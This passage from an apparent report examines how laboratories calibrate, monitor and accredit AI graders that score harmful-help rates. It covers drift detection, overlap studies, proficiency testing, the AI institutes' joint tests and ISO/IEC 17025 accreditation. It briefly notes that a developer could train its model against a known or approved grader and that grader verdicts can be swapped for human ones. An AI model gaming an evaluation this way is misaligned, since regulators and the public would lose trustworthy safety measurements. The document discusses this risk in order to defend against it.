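Li also shows that frequent checking can easily cause false alarms. A common practice is to compare recent grades with human ones after every new observation and raise an alarm at the 5% significance level. On data in which nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. Li's alternative measures evidence as the stake of a gambler who keeps betting that the grader has changed, at odds that give no advantage if it hasn't. If the grader hasn't changed, the chance that the stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, however often the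 laboratory checks. The method correctly attributed the change in all 60 runs in which the grader was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The letter "x" test is a good addition where the supplier returns probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did. Running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It can detect a single step of extra training, which may not alter any verdict, so an alarm should prompt an extra run of the check set rather than an immediate recalibration. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) pursues a similarly cheap test for users without privileged access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes having a trusted auditor use secret verification material to check a model's identity from the reasoning summaries that users see.

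The triggers for recalibration should include:

- a new version, or a notice that the old one will retire;
- a change in the returned model name or a breach on the check set;
- a rise in refusals or unreadable replies;
- any edit to the prompt, rubric or parser;
- a new assessed model or a new kind of request.

The last item applies even if the grader is frozen. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a loss of agreement with human judgement, which can happen when only the cases change. It also warns that rewording a prompt to fix known failures can make the grader fail on cases it used to get right.

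### An overlap study

Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire the laboratory's grader. While the old and new versions are both available, the laboratory runs them on the same 500 recent transcripts (an invented number).

| | New version flags | New version does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Old version does not flag | 4 | 436 | 440 |
| Total | 46 | 454 | 500 |

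The flag rate has fallen from 12.0% to 9.2%, even though the versions agree on 478 transcripts (95.6%) and Cohen's kappa is 0.77.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the drop. It uses only the 22 transcripts whose verdict changed. If neither version tended to flag more than the other, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 is

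2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero to four heads in 22 tosses. The 95% interval for the drop is about 1.0 to 4.6 points. With only 200 transcripts, the laboratory would have expected about seven changes in one direction and two in the other, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 18% of the time.

The laboratory should also run the old version twice, because some of the 22 changes may come from the grader's ordinary inconsistency. That inconsistency would tend to change grades in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

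Under the old version's calibration (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95), the drop in the flag rate from 12.0% to 9.2% lowers the measured harm rate from 8.2% to 4.9%. The rule that allows at most a 5% chance of a wrong pass required a measured harm rate of 5.8% or less, so the developer's model would now pass, even though its responses haven't changed.

The panel can find out which version is right by reading the 22 disputed transcripts, which takes about 11 hours of expert time. McNemar's test can't show this. Suppose 6 of the 18 dropped flags and 1 of the 4 new ones marked real harm. If the old calibration was right, about 41 of the 500 transcripts are harmful, and the old version caught 37 of them with 23 false flags. The new version catches 32 with 14 false flags, so its sensitivity is about 0.78 and its specificity about 0.97. Correcting its flag rate with these values gives a harm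 rate of 8.2% again.

These figures come from a handful of transcripts, so the laboratory should also run the new version on its 500 calibration items. The panel has already labelled them, and the labels remain valid after a grader is retired. At $0.00156 a call, the price Li measured for a strong grader and short items, this would cost less than a dollar.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one point instead of 2.8, the laboratory needs about 3,400 transcripts, assuming the same share of verdicts change. It can afford this because people only need to review the transcripts on which the two versions disagree. The laboratory can only run the comparison while the old version is still available.

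### Owning the grader, or having a spare

| Option | Accuracy | Cost | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that the laboratory runs | Close to commercial models on some tasks | Hardware and staff | As long as the laboratory keeps the files and software |
| Commercial version held in escrow | Same as the commercial grader | Fees and secure hosting | As long as the contract lasts |
| Several commercial suppliers | Better only if they make different mistakes | More calls, and a calibration for each | Versions still retire, but rarely all at once |

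In Sunkavalli's study, the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, had a typical error of 165 points out of 1,000, compared with 216 for the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that gap arose because Opus graded more severely. Subtracting each model's average severity leaves both with an error of about 160 points. Harm grading in specialist chemistry may favour stronger models more than essay grading does, so a laboratory has to compare candidates on its own reference set.

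Open weights keep a grader unchanged only if the laboratory runs the model itself. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. Self-hosting has risks too. The international network warns that a wrong prompt template or a software bug can degrade a model. A developer can also download the same weights and train its own model against the grader.

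Under escrow, a neutral body, perhaps a national measurement institute, would store a version of a commercial grader and run it for laboratories after the supplier retired it. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, but no AI developer appears to offer it for graders. Developers guard the weights of their best models closely, and the neutral body would need strong security and expensive hardware.

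Using several suppliers protects a laboratory if one suddenly withdraws its grader, provided the laboratory has already calibrated a spare. Zhang and Yang found that switching to another family of models was at least as disruptive as a version change, though this wasn't one of their main planned tests.

Most laboratories would probably do best with a commercial grader for daily work and a frozen open-weight one beside it. The frozen grader may be less accurate, but the laboratory can use it to regrade archived transcripts years later. If the gap between the two graders suddenly widens on the same check items, the commercial one has probably changed.

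### When the supplier's own system is under test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The disclosure reveals the conflict of interest but not how much it affected the figure. Even the direction of any effect is unclear, because a high figure may impress investors and alarm regulators. Graders' preference for their own answers seems smaller than early studies suggested, but a supplier can influence a result in other ways. For example, it decides when the grader changes, and an index that tracks growth needs either the same grader throughout or an overlap study at every change.

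The risk is greater when an independent laboratory tests a developer's system with that developer's own model as the grader. The developer then controls both the system being tested and the grader, which it could adjust remotely. It also receives the laboratory's prompt, rubric and control items.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to continually identify risks to its impartiality and to show how it eliminates or minimises them. The simplest way to do this is to choose a grader from a company with no stake in the result, although a direct rival of the tested model's developer has a stake too. A self-hosted open-weight grader does not give the developer access to the test, even if a competitor trained it.

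If the developer's model is the only one accurate enough to use as the grader, the laboratory can regrade a sample with other companies' models, as it does to check for self-preference, and report the harm rate under each grader. Rates of 8.2% from the developer's model and 8.9% from an unrelated one, for example, would give readers some evidence of how much the conflict of interest affects the results, which disclosure alone can't provide.

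## Comparing laboratories on the same transcripts

A laboratory can run every check described so far on its own, so none of them will expose a mistake that affects all its work. If its expert panel reads "serious injury" more strictly than other panels would, the reference set, the control items and the overlap study will all reflect that reading. NPL found the error in its resistance chain through work on another institute's amplifier. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires a laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist.

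In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same items under agreed conditions. It becomes proficiency testing when the organiser scores each laboratory against criteria set in advance. ISO/IEC 17043 covers how to run such schemes, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics.

### How a round works

1. The organiser prepares identical items. For lead in water, this means testing some of the bottles to show that they all contain the same amount. Transcripts are easier, because copies of a file are identical.
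2. It fixes an assigned value, which for harmful help would come from an expert panel's labels, and a tolerance that reflects how accurate the results need to be.
3. It sends out the items without the labels. Each laboratory uses its routine procedure, and laboratories may not compare notes.
4. Each laboratory returns its result by a deadline, with its stated uncertainty and its verdict on every transcript.
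5. The organiser scores the results and publishes them under code numbers.

Blind handling is harder to enforce with transcripts than with water samples. A laboratory's staff could read 500 transcripts in 83 hours, at ten minutes each, and submit their own judgements as the grader's. To make this harder, an organiser could hide the 500 among 20,000 others and score only the 500.

### Scoring one laboratory

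Suppose several laboratories grade the same 500 transcripts. The panel found 40 of them harmful, so the assigned rate is 8.0%, and the organiser has set the tolerance standard deviation at 1.5 percentage points (all figures are invented). The usual score is

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / tolerance standard deviation

A laboratory that reports 12.0% has z = 4.0 / 1.5, or 2.7. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and a score in between is questionable. This laboratory's score is questionable, so it should look for a cause, and it should investigate fully if its score in the next round is also questionable.

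A laboratory with a poor score can use its verdicts on individual transcripts to look for the cause. Suppose its grader flagged 36 of the 40 harmful transcripts and 24 of the 460 harmless ones, and the laboratory reported the raw flag rate of 12%. The grader is performing as its calibration predicts, but the laboratory failed to correct the rate. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would have given 8.2% and a score of about 0.2. Another laboratory might flag 20 harmful transcripts and 20 harmless ones, report exactly the true rate of 8.0%, and get a perfect score of zero even though its grader misses half the harmful transcripts. The organiser should therefore score each laboratory's sensitivity and specificity as well as its reported rate.

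ISO 13528 has variants of the score for other purposes:

| Score | What the 4.0-point gap is divided by | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | The tolerance, 1.5 points | 2.7 | Questionable |
| z′ | The tolerance combined with the panel's standard uncertainty of 0.8 points | 2.4 | Questionable |
| Eₙ, if the laboratory stated ±5 points | Both expanded uncertainties combined, 5.2 points | 0.8 | The gap is within the stated uncertainties |
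| Eₙ, if the laboratory stated ±2 points | Both expanded uncertainties combined, 2.6 points | 1.6 | The laboratory's uncertainty is probably too small |

The z′ score avoids penalising a laboratory for uncertainty in the panel's scores. The limit for Eₙ is 1, which a laboratory can meet simply by reporting a large uncertainty. A careful organiser would publish both z and Eₙ, because a laboratory can report its uncertainty honestly and its results can still be too inaccurate to use.

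### What the AI institutes have compared

No scheme appears to exist for comparing how different laboratories' AI graders score the same transcripts. The nearest equivalents are the joint testing exercises run by the international network of government AI institutes.

The network began with a pilot in October and November 2024, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute measured 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The teams shared code and logs, and traced the gap to how each program extracted the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. Its institute had no reason to doubt the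 original score until it saw the others.

The three scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark were 73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%. They differed mainly because the teams had prompted the model differently. The UK and US institutes had stated uncertainties of only 0.4 and 0.3 points, which evidently left out the much larger effect of the choice of prompt.

The latest round is a bilateral one. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report how the Singapore and Korean institutes ran the same 12 office and customer-service tasks through test systems that each had built separately. Each institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran three AI agents ten times on each. Here is the share of correctness criteria that the agents met on the six Korean tasks:

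| Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Singapore's runs, if excluded runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86.4% | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Model B | 93.5% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Model C | 89.7% | 74.2% | 79.0% |

Model B came first in Singapore and Model A in Korea. One likely reason is that Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit its step limit, whereas no Korean run hit a limit. This exclusion alone could account for up to 10.7 points of Model C's 15.5-point gap (last column). The rest could come from chance or from differences between the two systems, such as their tools and simulated users.

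In its account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, UK AISI promises more guidance, especially on agents, but announces no new joint test. None of these exercises had several institutes run their own graders on the same transcripts and compare the results with an assigned value. The pilot and the bilateral round compared whole test systems, so the transcripts differed before anyone graded them.

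### How far graders and people disagreed

Two larger rounds compared AI graders with human annotators. In the multilingual round, which ran until February 2025, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models in ten languages. An AI model and annotators from the participating institutes both graded the responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader and the annotators disagreed more than 5% of the time in six languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common cause was that the grader often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content.

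The Japanese institute published its full counts for one benchmark:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the grader | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses that the grader rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

Agreement was higher for Model 2, although the grader caught a smaller share of its unacceptable responses (37% against 51%). If the annotators' rates were the assigned values and the tolerance were 1.5 points, the grader would score −6.7 and −3.2, both unsatisfactory. The annotators could see which model had written each response and the grader's verdict on it, which may have drawn their labels towards the grader's and made these scores better than they should be.

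The institutes had considered this a flaw, and for the 2025 round on AI agents they kept the graders' verdicts separate from the annotation sheets. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which two agents attempted in nine languages. Two AI models graded the records. Depending on the language, the larger model disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the annotators, but stricter in Mandarin. These rates are not comparable with those of the multilingual round, which used other models and simpler tasks.

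In the Singapore–Korea round, people checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes had given the grader narrow factual questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), instead of asking whether an email disclosed anything sensitive. Because each run has many criteria, they agreed on every criterion in only 91.7% of runs in Singapore's sample. Both institutes used the same grader, so the difference between 99.3% and 95.6% must come from the runs, the annotators or chance.

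Annotators also differed from one another. In the multilingual round, a French annotator judged a response about disabling copyright protection detailed enough to act on, while the English annotator judged a similar response not detailed enough. Canadian staff checked the Cantonese responses under Canadian law and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired there. A proficiency test with such items would partly measure which country each laboratory was in, so the organiser has to state the jurisdiction in the definition.

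### When every laboratory uses the same grader

Proficiency testing works best when laboratories make independent mistakes. AI evaluators may choose from a handful of leading models, and laboratories that choose the same one will agree for that reason alone.

Suppose ten laboratories grade the 500 transcripts, of which 40 are harmful. Eight use model X, which overlooks many cases of well-disguised harm, and report rates between 5.6% and 6.4%. The other two use different models and report 7.8% and 8.4%, close to the true 8.0%. If the organiser has no panel, it may use the median result, 6.0%, as the assigned value, as organisers often do in other fields.

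The organiser could also set its tolerance from the spread of the results, which is about 0.3 points by a robust estimate that gives little weight to outliers. With that tolerance, the two most accurate laboratories score about 6 and 8 and fail badly, while the other eight pass. The standard formula puts the uncertainty of the 6.0% figure at about 0.1 points, but the figure is wrong by 2.0 points. The formula assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If the errors of ten laboratories have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, their average is only slightly more precise than one laboratory's result.

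A panel's assigned value keeps the two good laboratories from failing, but the other eight may still pass. With an assigned value of 8.0% and a tolerance of 1.5 points, those eight score between −1.6 and −1.1, which is satisfactory. Their fault is visible only when the scores are viewed together, because all eight are too low. If their errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all eight would fall on the same side less than 1% of the time.

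Medical schemes face a similar problem when many hospitals buy the same analyser, and they often report results separately for each type of instrument. An AI scheme could do the same if every laboratory declared its underlying model, including the one inside any commercial grading product. Graders built on different models can still share a bias. Chang and colleagues' graders came from three developers, and all of them marked down short answers.

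In the Singapore–Korea round, the two institutes used the same model as both grader and simulated user, so a weakness in that model would have affected both sets of results in much the same way. Only the human check of a tenth of the runs could have revealed it.

### Separating laboratory, prompt and model

When each laboratory runs only its own configuration, a difference between two results could come from the model, the prompt, or anything else the laboratory does, such as how its parser treats unreadable replies. The remedy is a crossed design, in which every laboratory runs every combination on the same transcripts. In this invented example, two laboratories each run two models with two prompts:

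| | Model X, prompt 1 | Model X, prompt 2 | Model Y, prompt 1 | Model Y, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Laboratory 2 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 8.8% |

Suppose Laboratory 1 normally uses model X with prompt 1, and Laboratory 2 uses model Y with prompt 2. In an ordinary round, Laboratory 1 would flag 6.0% of transcripts and Laboratory 2 would flag 8.8%, so Laboratory 2 would seem to flag more. The full table shows that Laboratory 2 flags 1.0 point less than Laboratory 1 when both use the same model and prompt. Model Y adds 3.0 points and prompt 2 adds 0.8, so the ordinary round would hide the laboratory's own effect within a gap of 2.8 points (3.0 + 0.8 − 1.0).

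Real results won't add up so neatly, because a prompt that makes one model stricter may make another more lenient. Analysts can add terms for such interactions, and repeated runs show how much of the remaining variation is chance. Two laboratories are too few to estimate how much laboratories in general differ. Even a perfect analysis of the table would explain only why the results differ, so analysts still need the panel's labels to determine which results are right.

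The institutes have already used a suitable statistical method. In the cybersecurity part of the agent round, the UK, Australian and EU teams ran two AI models on hacking exercises, varying settings such as temperature, prompts and tools. They fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates the effect of each setting while allowing for differences between tasks. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. However, the teams divided the variations among themselves, and their best-fitting model has no term for the institute. A difference between institutes could therefore appear as the effect of a setting, although the teams had run common baselines to check that their systems matched.

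For harmful help, four laboratories each running three prompts on three models would need 36 runs, or 18,000 grading calls on 500 transcripts. At the price Li measured for short items, that would cost under $30, although long agent transcripts would cost much more. With many laboratories, the organiser could ask each for two runs, one with its own configuration and one with a common configuration supplied by the organiser. Differences between the common runs come from the laboratories' handling and from chance. The gap between a laboratory's two runs shows how much its choice of model and prompt matters, but can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

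## Getting a laboratory accredited to use an AI grader

A developer that needs one assessment usually hires one laboratory, so it can't compare results from several. If the laboratory is accredited, the developer doesn't need to, because an outside body has already checked that the laboratory is competent. If the laboratory relies on an AI grader, the accreditor has to decide how the grader fits into the accreditation.

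### What an accreditor recognises

Each accreditation certificate comes with a scope, which lists the test methods and the materials they apply to. Qalitex Laboratories (2026), a commercial testing firm, warns that some brands accept certificates from laboratories that merely claim to follow ISO/IEC 17025. For the laboratory with 120 flags, the test would be measuring the share of responses that give harmful help. The grader would be part of the laboratory's equipment, its method, or both.

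A laboratory can replace a broken balance with a similar one, calibrate it and continue working. If it modifies a method it developed, it has to validate the method again and may need the accreditor's approval before it reports accredited results. A laboratory should validate a new grading model as carefully as a new method, even though the model looks like equipment and the rubric, prompt and aggregation rule look like the method. In Sunkavalli's essay study, a single model upgrade lowered the average grade by 133 points out of 1,000.

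Accreditors can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within stated limits if it has an approved procedure. This would suit graders whose suppliers retire versions every few months. The procedure could be an overlap study with preset limits.

*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), joint advice from the British and German accreditors, UKAS and DAkkS, adds no new requirements. It treats an AI system used in an evaluation as a technical resource that the laboratory must validate. The laboratory must also tell its accreditor what the system does, what data went into it, where in the process it is used and how heavily the laboratory relies on it. People must make the final decisions on whether something conforms.

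The grader may therefore produce 1,000 verdicts, but a person has to decide whether the model meets the 10% limit. A script that compared the rate with the limit and issued a pass would break this rule even if its arithmetic were right. Tests in which one confirmed failure is enough to fail the model are harder to classify, because the grader's verdict then nearly decides the result. Having people read every flagged transcript solves only part of this problem, because the unflagged transcripts still pass without anyone looking at them.

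### Approving the grader itself

Legal metrology starts with approving the instrument's design. For example, a national authority must test a specimen of a new petrol pump and approve the type before the maker can sell it. Inspectors then check each pump before use and at intervals afterwards.

An authority could test one AI grader configuration on a large private reference set and publish a certificate stating the exact version, the intended use and the permitted errors. One set of expert labels would then serve many laboratories, which would help small ones most. Copies of a model file are identical, so there would be no manufacturing differences to account for.

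The UK already has a legal basis for approving a similar tool. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require platforms to use accredited technology to find terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. A report for Ofcom describes third-party accreditation, in which an approved organisation tests or audits the technology against set requirements. It also describes combining this with self-assessment.

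Type approval has three weaknesses for a harm grader. An authority can't approve a hosted model that the supplier may change overnight. A developer who knows which grader is approved can train a model against it. A grader's error rates also depend on the model being assessed, whereas a petrol pump measures much the same liquid throughout its life, so a laboratory with an approved grader would still have to label a sample of each new model's responses. Approval could save some of the work of choosing a grader, but it couldn't replace accreditation of the laboratory.

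### An assessor's visit

Suppose the laboratory applies for accreditation for its harmful-help test. The assessors read its procedures, visit, watch staff work, and trace a finished report back through every record. In this example, they choose the report with a harm rate of 8.2% ± 5.1%. The table follows the order of ISO/IEC 17025.

| Clause | Evidence the laboratory could show today | Gap |
|---|---|---|
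| Impartiality (4.1) | A register of conflicts, including who built the grader | The developer chooses and pays the laboratory |
| Staff (6.2) | Panel members' qualifications and their agreement with a second panel | No recognised qualification in running AI graders |
| Equipment (6.4) | Saved configuration, daily check set, control charts | Only the supplier's word for which model answered |
| Traceability (6.5) | A certified reference set of 300 responses and the labelling procedure | No accredited producer of such sets |
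| Method validation (7.2) | Error rates by topic, and tests with changed features | No agreed limits, and uncertain transfer to new models |
| Uncertainty (7.6) | The uncertainty budget | Too few assessed models to estimate how much the error rates vary |
| Validity checks (7.7) | Hidden control items and regraded transcripts | No proficiency testing scheme |
| Reporting (7.8) | The rate, its uncertainty, the definition and the decision rule | No common format |

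To meet the impartiality requirement in ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must manage conflicts of interest, but it needn't be independent. The standard covers in-house laboratories, so a developer's own evaluation team could earn accreditation for testing the developer's models.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for outside bodies that check AI systems. Evaluators would not assess a company in which they or their close family hold shares, and evaluating organisations would not sell remediation or advice to the companies they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, so they have an interest in such rules. An assessor could also ask who can stop the laboratory from publishing a finding. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September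 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and disputes over publication have already begun.

**Staff** must have authorisation for particular tasks, such as approving a new grader version or interpreting results. UKAS and DAkkS add that training must cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. The laboratory can measure this bias by giving reviewers some deliberately wrong verdicts and recording how many they overturn.

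For **equipment**, the laboratory has to describe the grader's training data when it notifies the accreditor, but suppliers of commercial models rarely disclose this in detail. The laboratory can only admit this and offer its own test results. The assessor will also ask about confidentiality, because transcripts of an unreleased model may go to a rival developer's servers. UKAS and DAkkS mention local processing as one safeguard, which is possible with an open-weight grader.

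To show traceability, the laboratory has to argue that its written labelling procedure is an acceptable reference, since no SI unit applies. The argument would be easier to make if other laboratories used the same procedure.

Validation gives the laboratory a lot of freedom. ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to set requirements for its method, test the method against them and record the outcome, but sets no minimum accuracy for a harm grader. One laboratory could require a specificity of 0.95 and another only 0.80, and both could pass. If 82 of 1,000 responses were harmful, a grader with a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90 would produce about 184 false flags and 74 correct ones. An assessor can check that the laboratory's limits suit its claims, but without published limits the outcome depends heavily on the assessor's expertise.

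A good assessor would notice that the uncertainty budget leaves out how much the grader's specificity varies between assessed models. Including this variation raises the expanded uncertainty from 5.1 to 6.7 points, so the laboratory has to correct the report.

Validity checks include comparisons with other laboratories where these are available and appropriate, so the lack of a comparison scheme doesn't prevent accreditation. The laboratory could instead exchange 500 transcripts with one competitor. Its report must state that the results relate only to the items it tested, so that readers don't treat a result of 8.2% as a permanent property of the developer's model.

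### A narrow scope and a broad one

The laboratory's application has to include a draft scope. Here are two (the document codes and figures are invented):

| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | Saved English text responses to the chemical and cyber requests in set R3 | AI systems |
| Property | Share of responses that a panel following procedure P4 would label as harmful help | Safety |
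| Method | Procedure T7: AI grader, plus panel labels on at least 300 random responses from each assessed model | AI-assisted evaluation |
| Range | Rates up to 10%, with an expanded uncertainty of at most 4 points | Not stated |
| Exclusions | Severe failures, uplift, and responses that the panel cannot judge | None |

An assessor can test every line of the narrow scope. She can ask for the 300 labels, repeat the calculation, and have a second panel apply P4 to a sample. She has nothing definite to check in the broad scope, because "safety" could mean few refusals of harmless questions, few dangerous answers, or no severe failure in a billion requests. A laboratory might measure one of these well and be unable to measure another.

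The narrow scope is defensible largely because the measurement relies mostly on people. By the earlier calculation, the grader improves precision about as much as 90 extra labels would. A laboratory that wants to rely more on its grader should choose a property with a better reference. For instance, it could measure how often an AI agent discloses a planted password in an email. A program can find exact copies of the password, so the panel needs to check only paraphrased or partial disclosures.

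Kalkar and colleagues also want recognition to cover defined categories of work. An evaluator recognised for assessing classroom AI tutors would not automatically qualify to assess cyber capabilities. If one organisation lacks some of the expertise needed, several could apply together, with one of them accountable.

### Who accredits, and for what

ILAC used to oversee the accreditors of laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) oversaw the accreditors of certification bodies. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both on 1 January 2026, and since April it has called itself Global ACI (2026). Its members are the national accreditors, which assess one another, and it doesn't accredit laboratories itself. ENAC, Spain's accreditor, reports that it had 156 initial members. Accreditations issued under the older arrangements remain valid.

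Some accreditors already work on AI, in three rather different areas.

- **Tests of AI products.** Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that France's accreditor, COFRAC, accredited CLR Labs for testing whether face and fingerprint systems can detect fakes. The scope names published standards, including ISO/IEC 30107-3 and the European specification CEN/TS 18099.
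- **Certification of management systems.** UKAS accredits firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, BSI received the first such accreditation in January 2026.
- **Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act.** The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess three categories of biometric AI.

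The closest precedent is CLR Labs, which tests biometric systems. Its testers make the fake fingers and masks themselves, so they know the right answer for every trial and can count the system's mistakes directly. They also have published methods to follow. Tests of AI graders lack both advantages, and nobody has published an equivalent standard for deciding whether a response gives harmful help. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is of little use here, because an organisation can manage its AI carefully and still run a grader that misses half of the harmful responses.

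Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a service closer to AI grading. Since October 2026, BSI has offered to test finished applications such as chatbots and summarisers. The tests can cover factual consistency, toxicity and summary quality, which evaluators often use AI graders to assess. BSI doesn't appear to have announced ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for this service. A buyer would need to ask how BSI scores toxicity and what its error rates are.

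In security testing, CREST accredits companies that try to break into clients' systems with permission. In July it introduced optional requirements for responsible AI use (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*), and ten providers had joined the scheme by September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). A person can check a security hole that an AI tool finds by trying to reproduce it, but a harm grader's verdict has no such check.

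The UK government considered accreditation for AI evaluators and postponed it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market. The chartered accountants' institute ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) summarises the options.

| Option | Benefit | Drawback |
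|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | Clear skills and careers | Few training providers, and skills that soon become outdated |
| Certify processes, such as a bias audit | Quick standardisation | Cost to small firms, and standards that may be too static |
| Have UKAS accredit firms | A mark of competence and impartiality | Standards limited in number and scope |

The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the roadmap's view that the market is too young to develop "generalisable requirements to certify organisations". The government chose to start with individuals and, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, treats the other two options as longer-term goals. Work on the missing measurement methods has begun. The government announced a Centre for AI Measurement under NPL in February 2026, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes NPL and the AI Security Institute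 as central to the measurement work.

### What the laws require of evaluators

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (voluntary, 2025) | Signatories with the most capable models use adequately qualified, independent external evaluators, with some exceptions |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Organisations that want the state's designation by 2028 must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
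| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | From 2028, large frontier developers undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risk by competent, financially independent auditors |

The EU code defines an adequately qualified evaluator mainly by expertise, technical skill and information security. A developer can go without one if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. The code expects rigorous, reproducible evaluations but doesn't require accreditation.

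As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, the American laws don't require ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation either. SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to hire a designated organisation. The Illinois law makes audits compulsory but doesn't name a body to decide which auditors are competent. A developer could therefore choose an auditor with an unvalidated grader and argue that the auditor's staff are well qualified. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and readers could easily mistake registration for a sign of quality.

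Accreditation could help clarify these vague terms. A laboratory with the narrow scope above would have strong evidence of "documented methods" for measuring harmful help, but none for assessing whether a model could evade human control. An agency that accepted the certificate without reading the scope would be treating the laboratory as accredited for work that no accreditor had approved.

### Whether accreditation is premature

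Kalkar and colleagues object that an evaluator can perfectly apply a method that doesn't support the claim being made. For example, a laboratory could run the refusal grader from the earlier table consistently, keep excellent records and still report refusals as "harm". ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation, but a laboratory that developed its own method also designs the validation, and an assessor on a short visit may not question the method's premise.

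Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet. UKAS and DAkkS hold that the existing standards apply to accredited bodies that use AI. Both positions can be right, because the general rules cover any laboratory, but no specialised criteria define how good a harm grader must be.

Forensic science shows how serious this gap can be. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods that match fingerprints, bullets and other marks. It accepted a method as valid only if suitable studies had measured how often examiners were wrong. Firearms comparison fell short because PCAST found only one suitably designed study. In that study, when examiners reached a conclusion about cartridge cases from different guns, they wrongly declared a match about 1 time in 66. Most publicly funded American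 crime laboratories were already accredited, and many compared firearms evidence for the courts. PCAST concluded that accreditation, protocols and proficiency tests can't substitute for evidence that a method works. The FBI and prosecutors disputed the report, and researchers have since carried out more firearms studies.

Running an AI grader on 10,000 items with known answers takes hours, whereas testing human examiners on that scale takes years. An accreditor could therefore refuse to accredit any scope of work that lacks published error rates on realistic items. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that separate institutions run such validation studies, and that evaluators disclose when no validated method exists for a question. But a study of today's models gives limited evidence about next year's models, so the accreditor would also have to require new labels for each model assessed.

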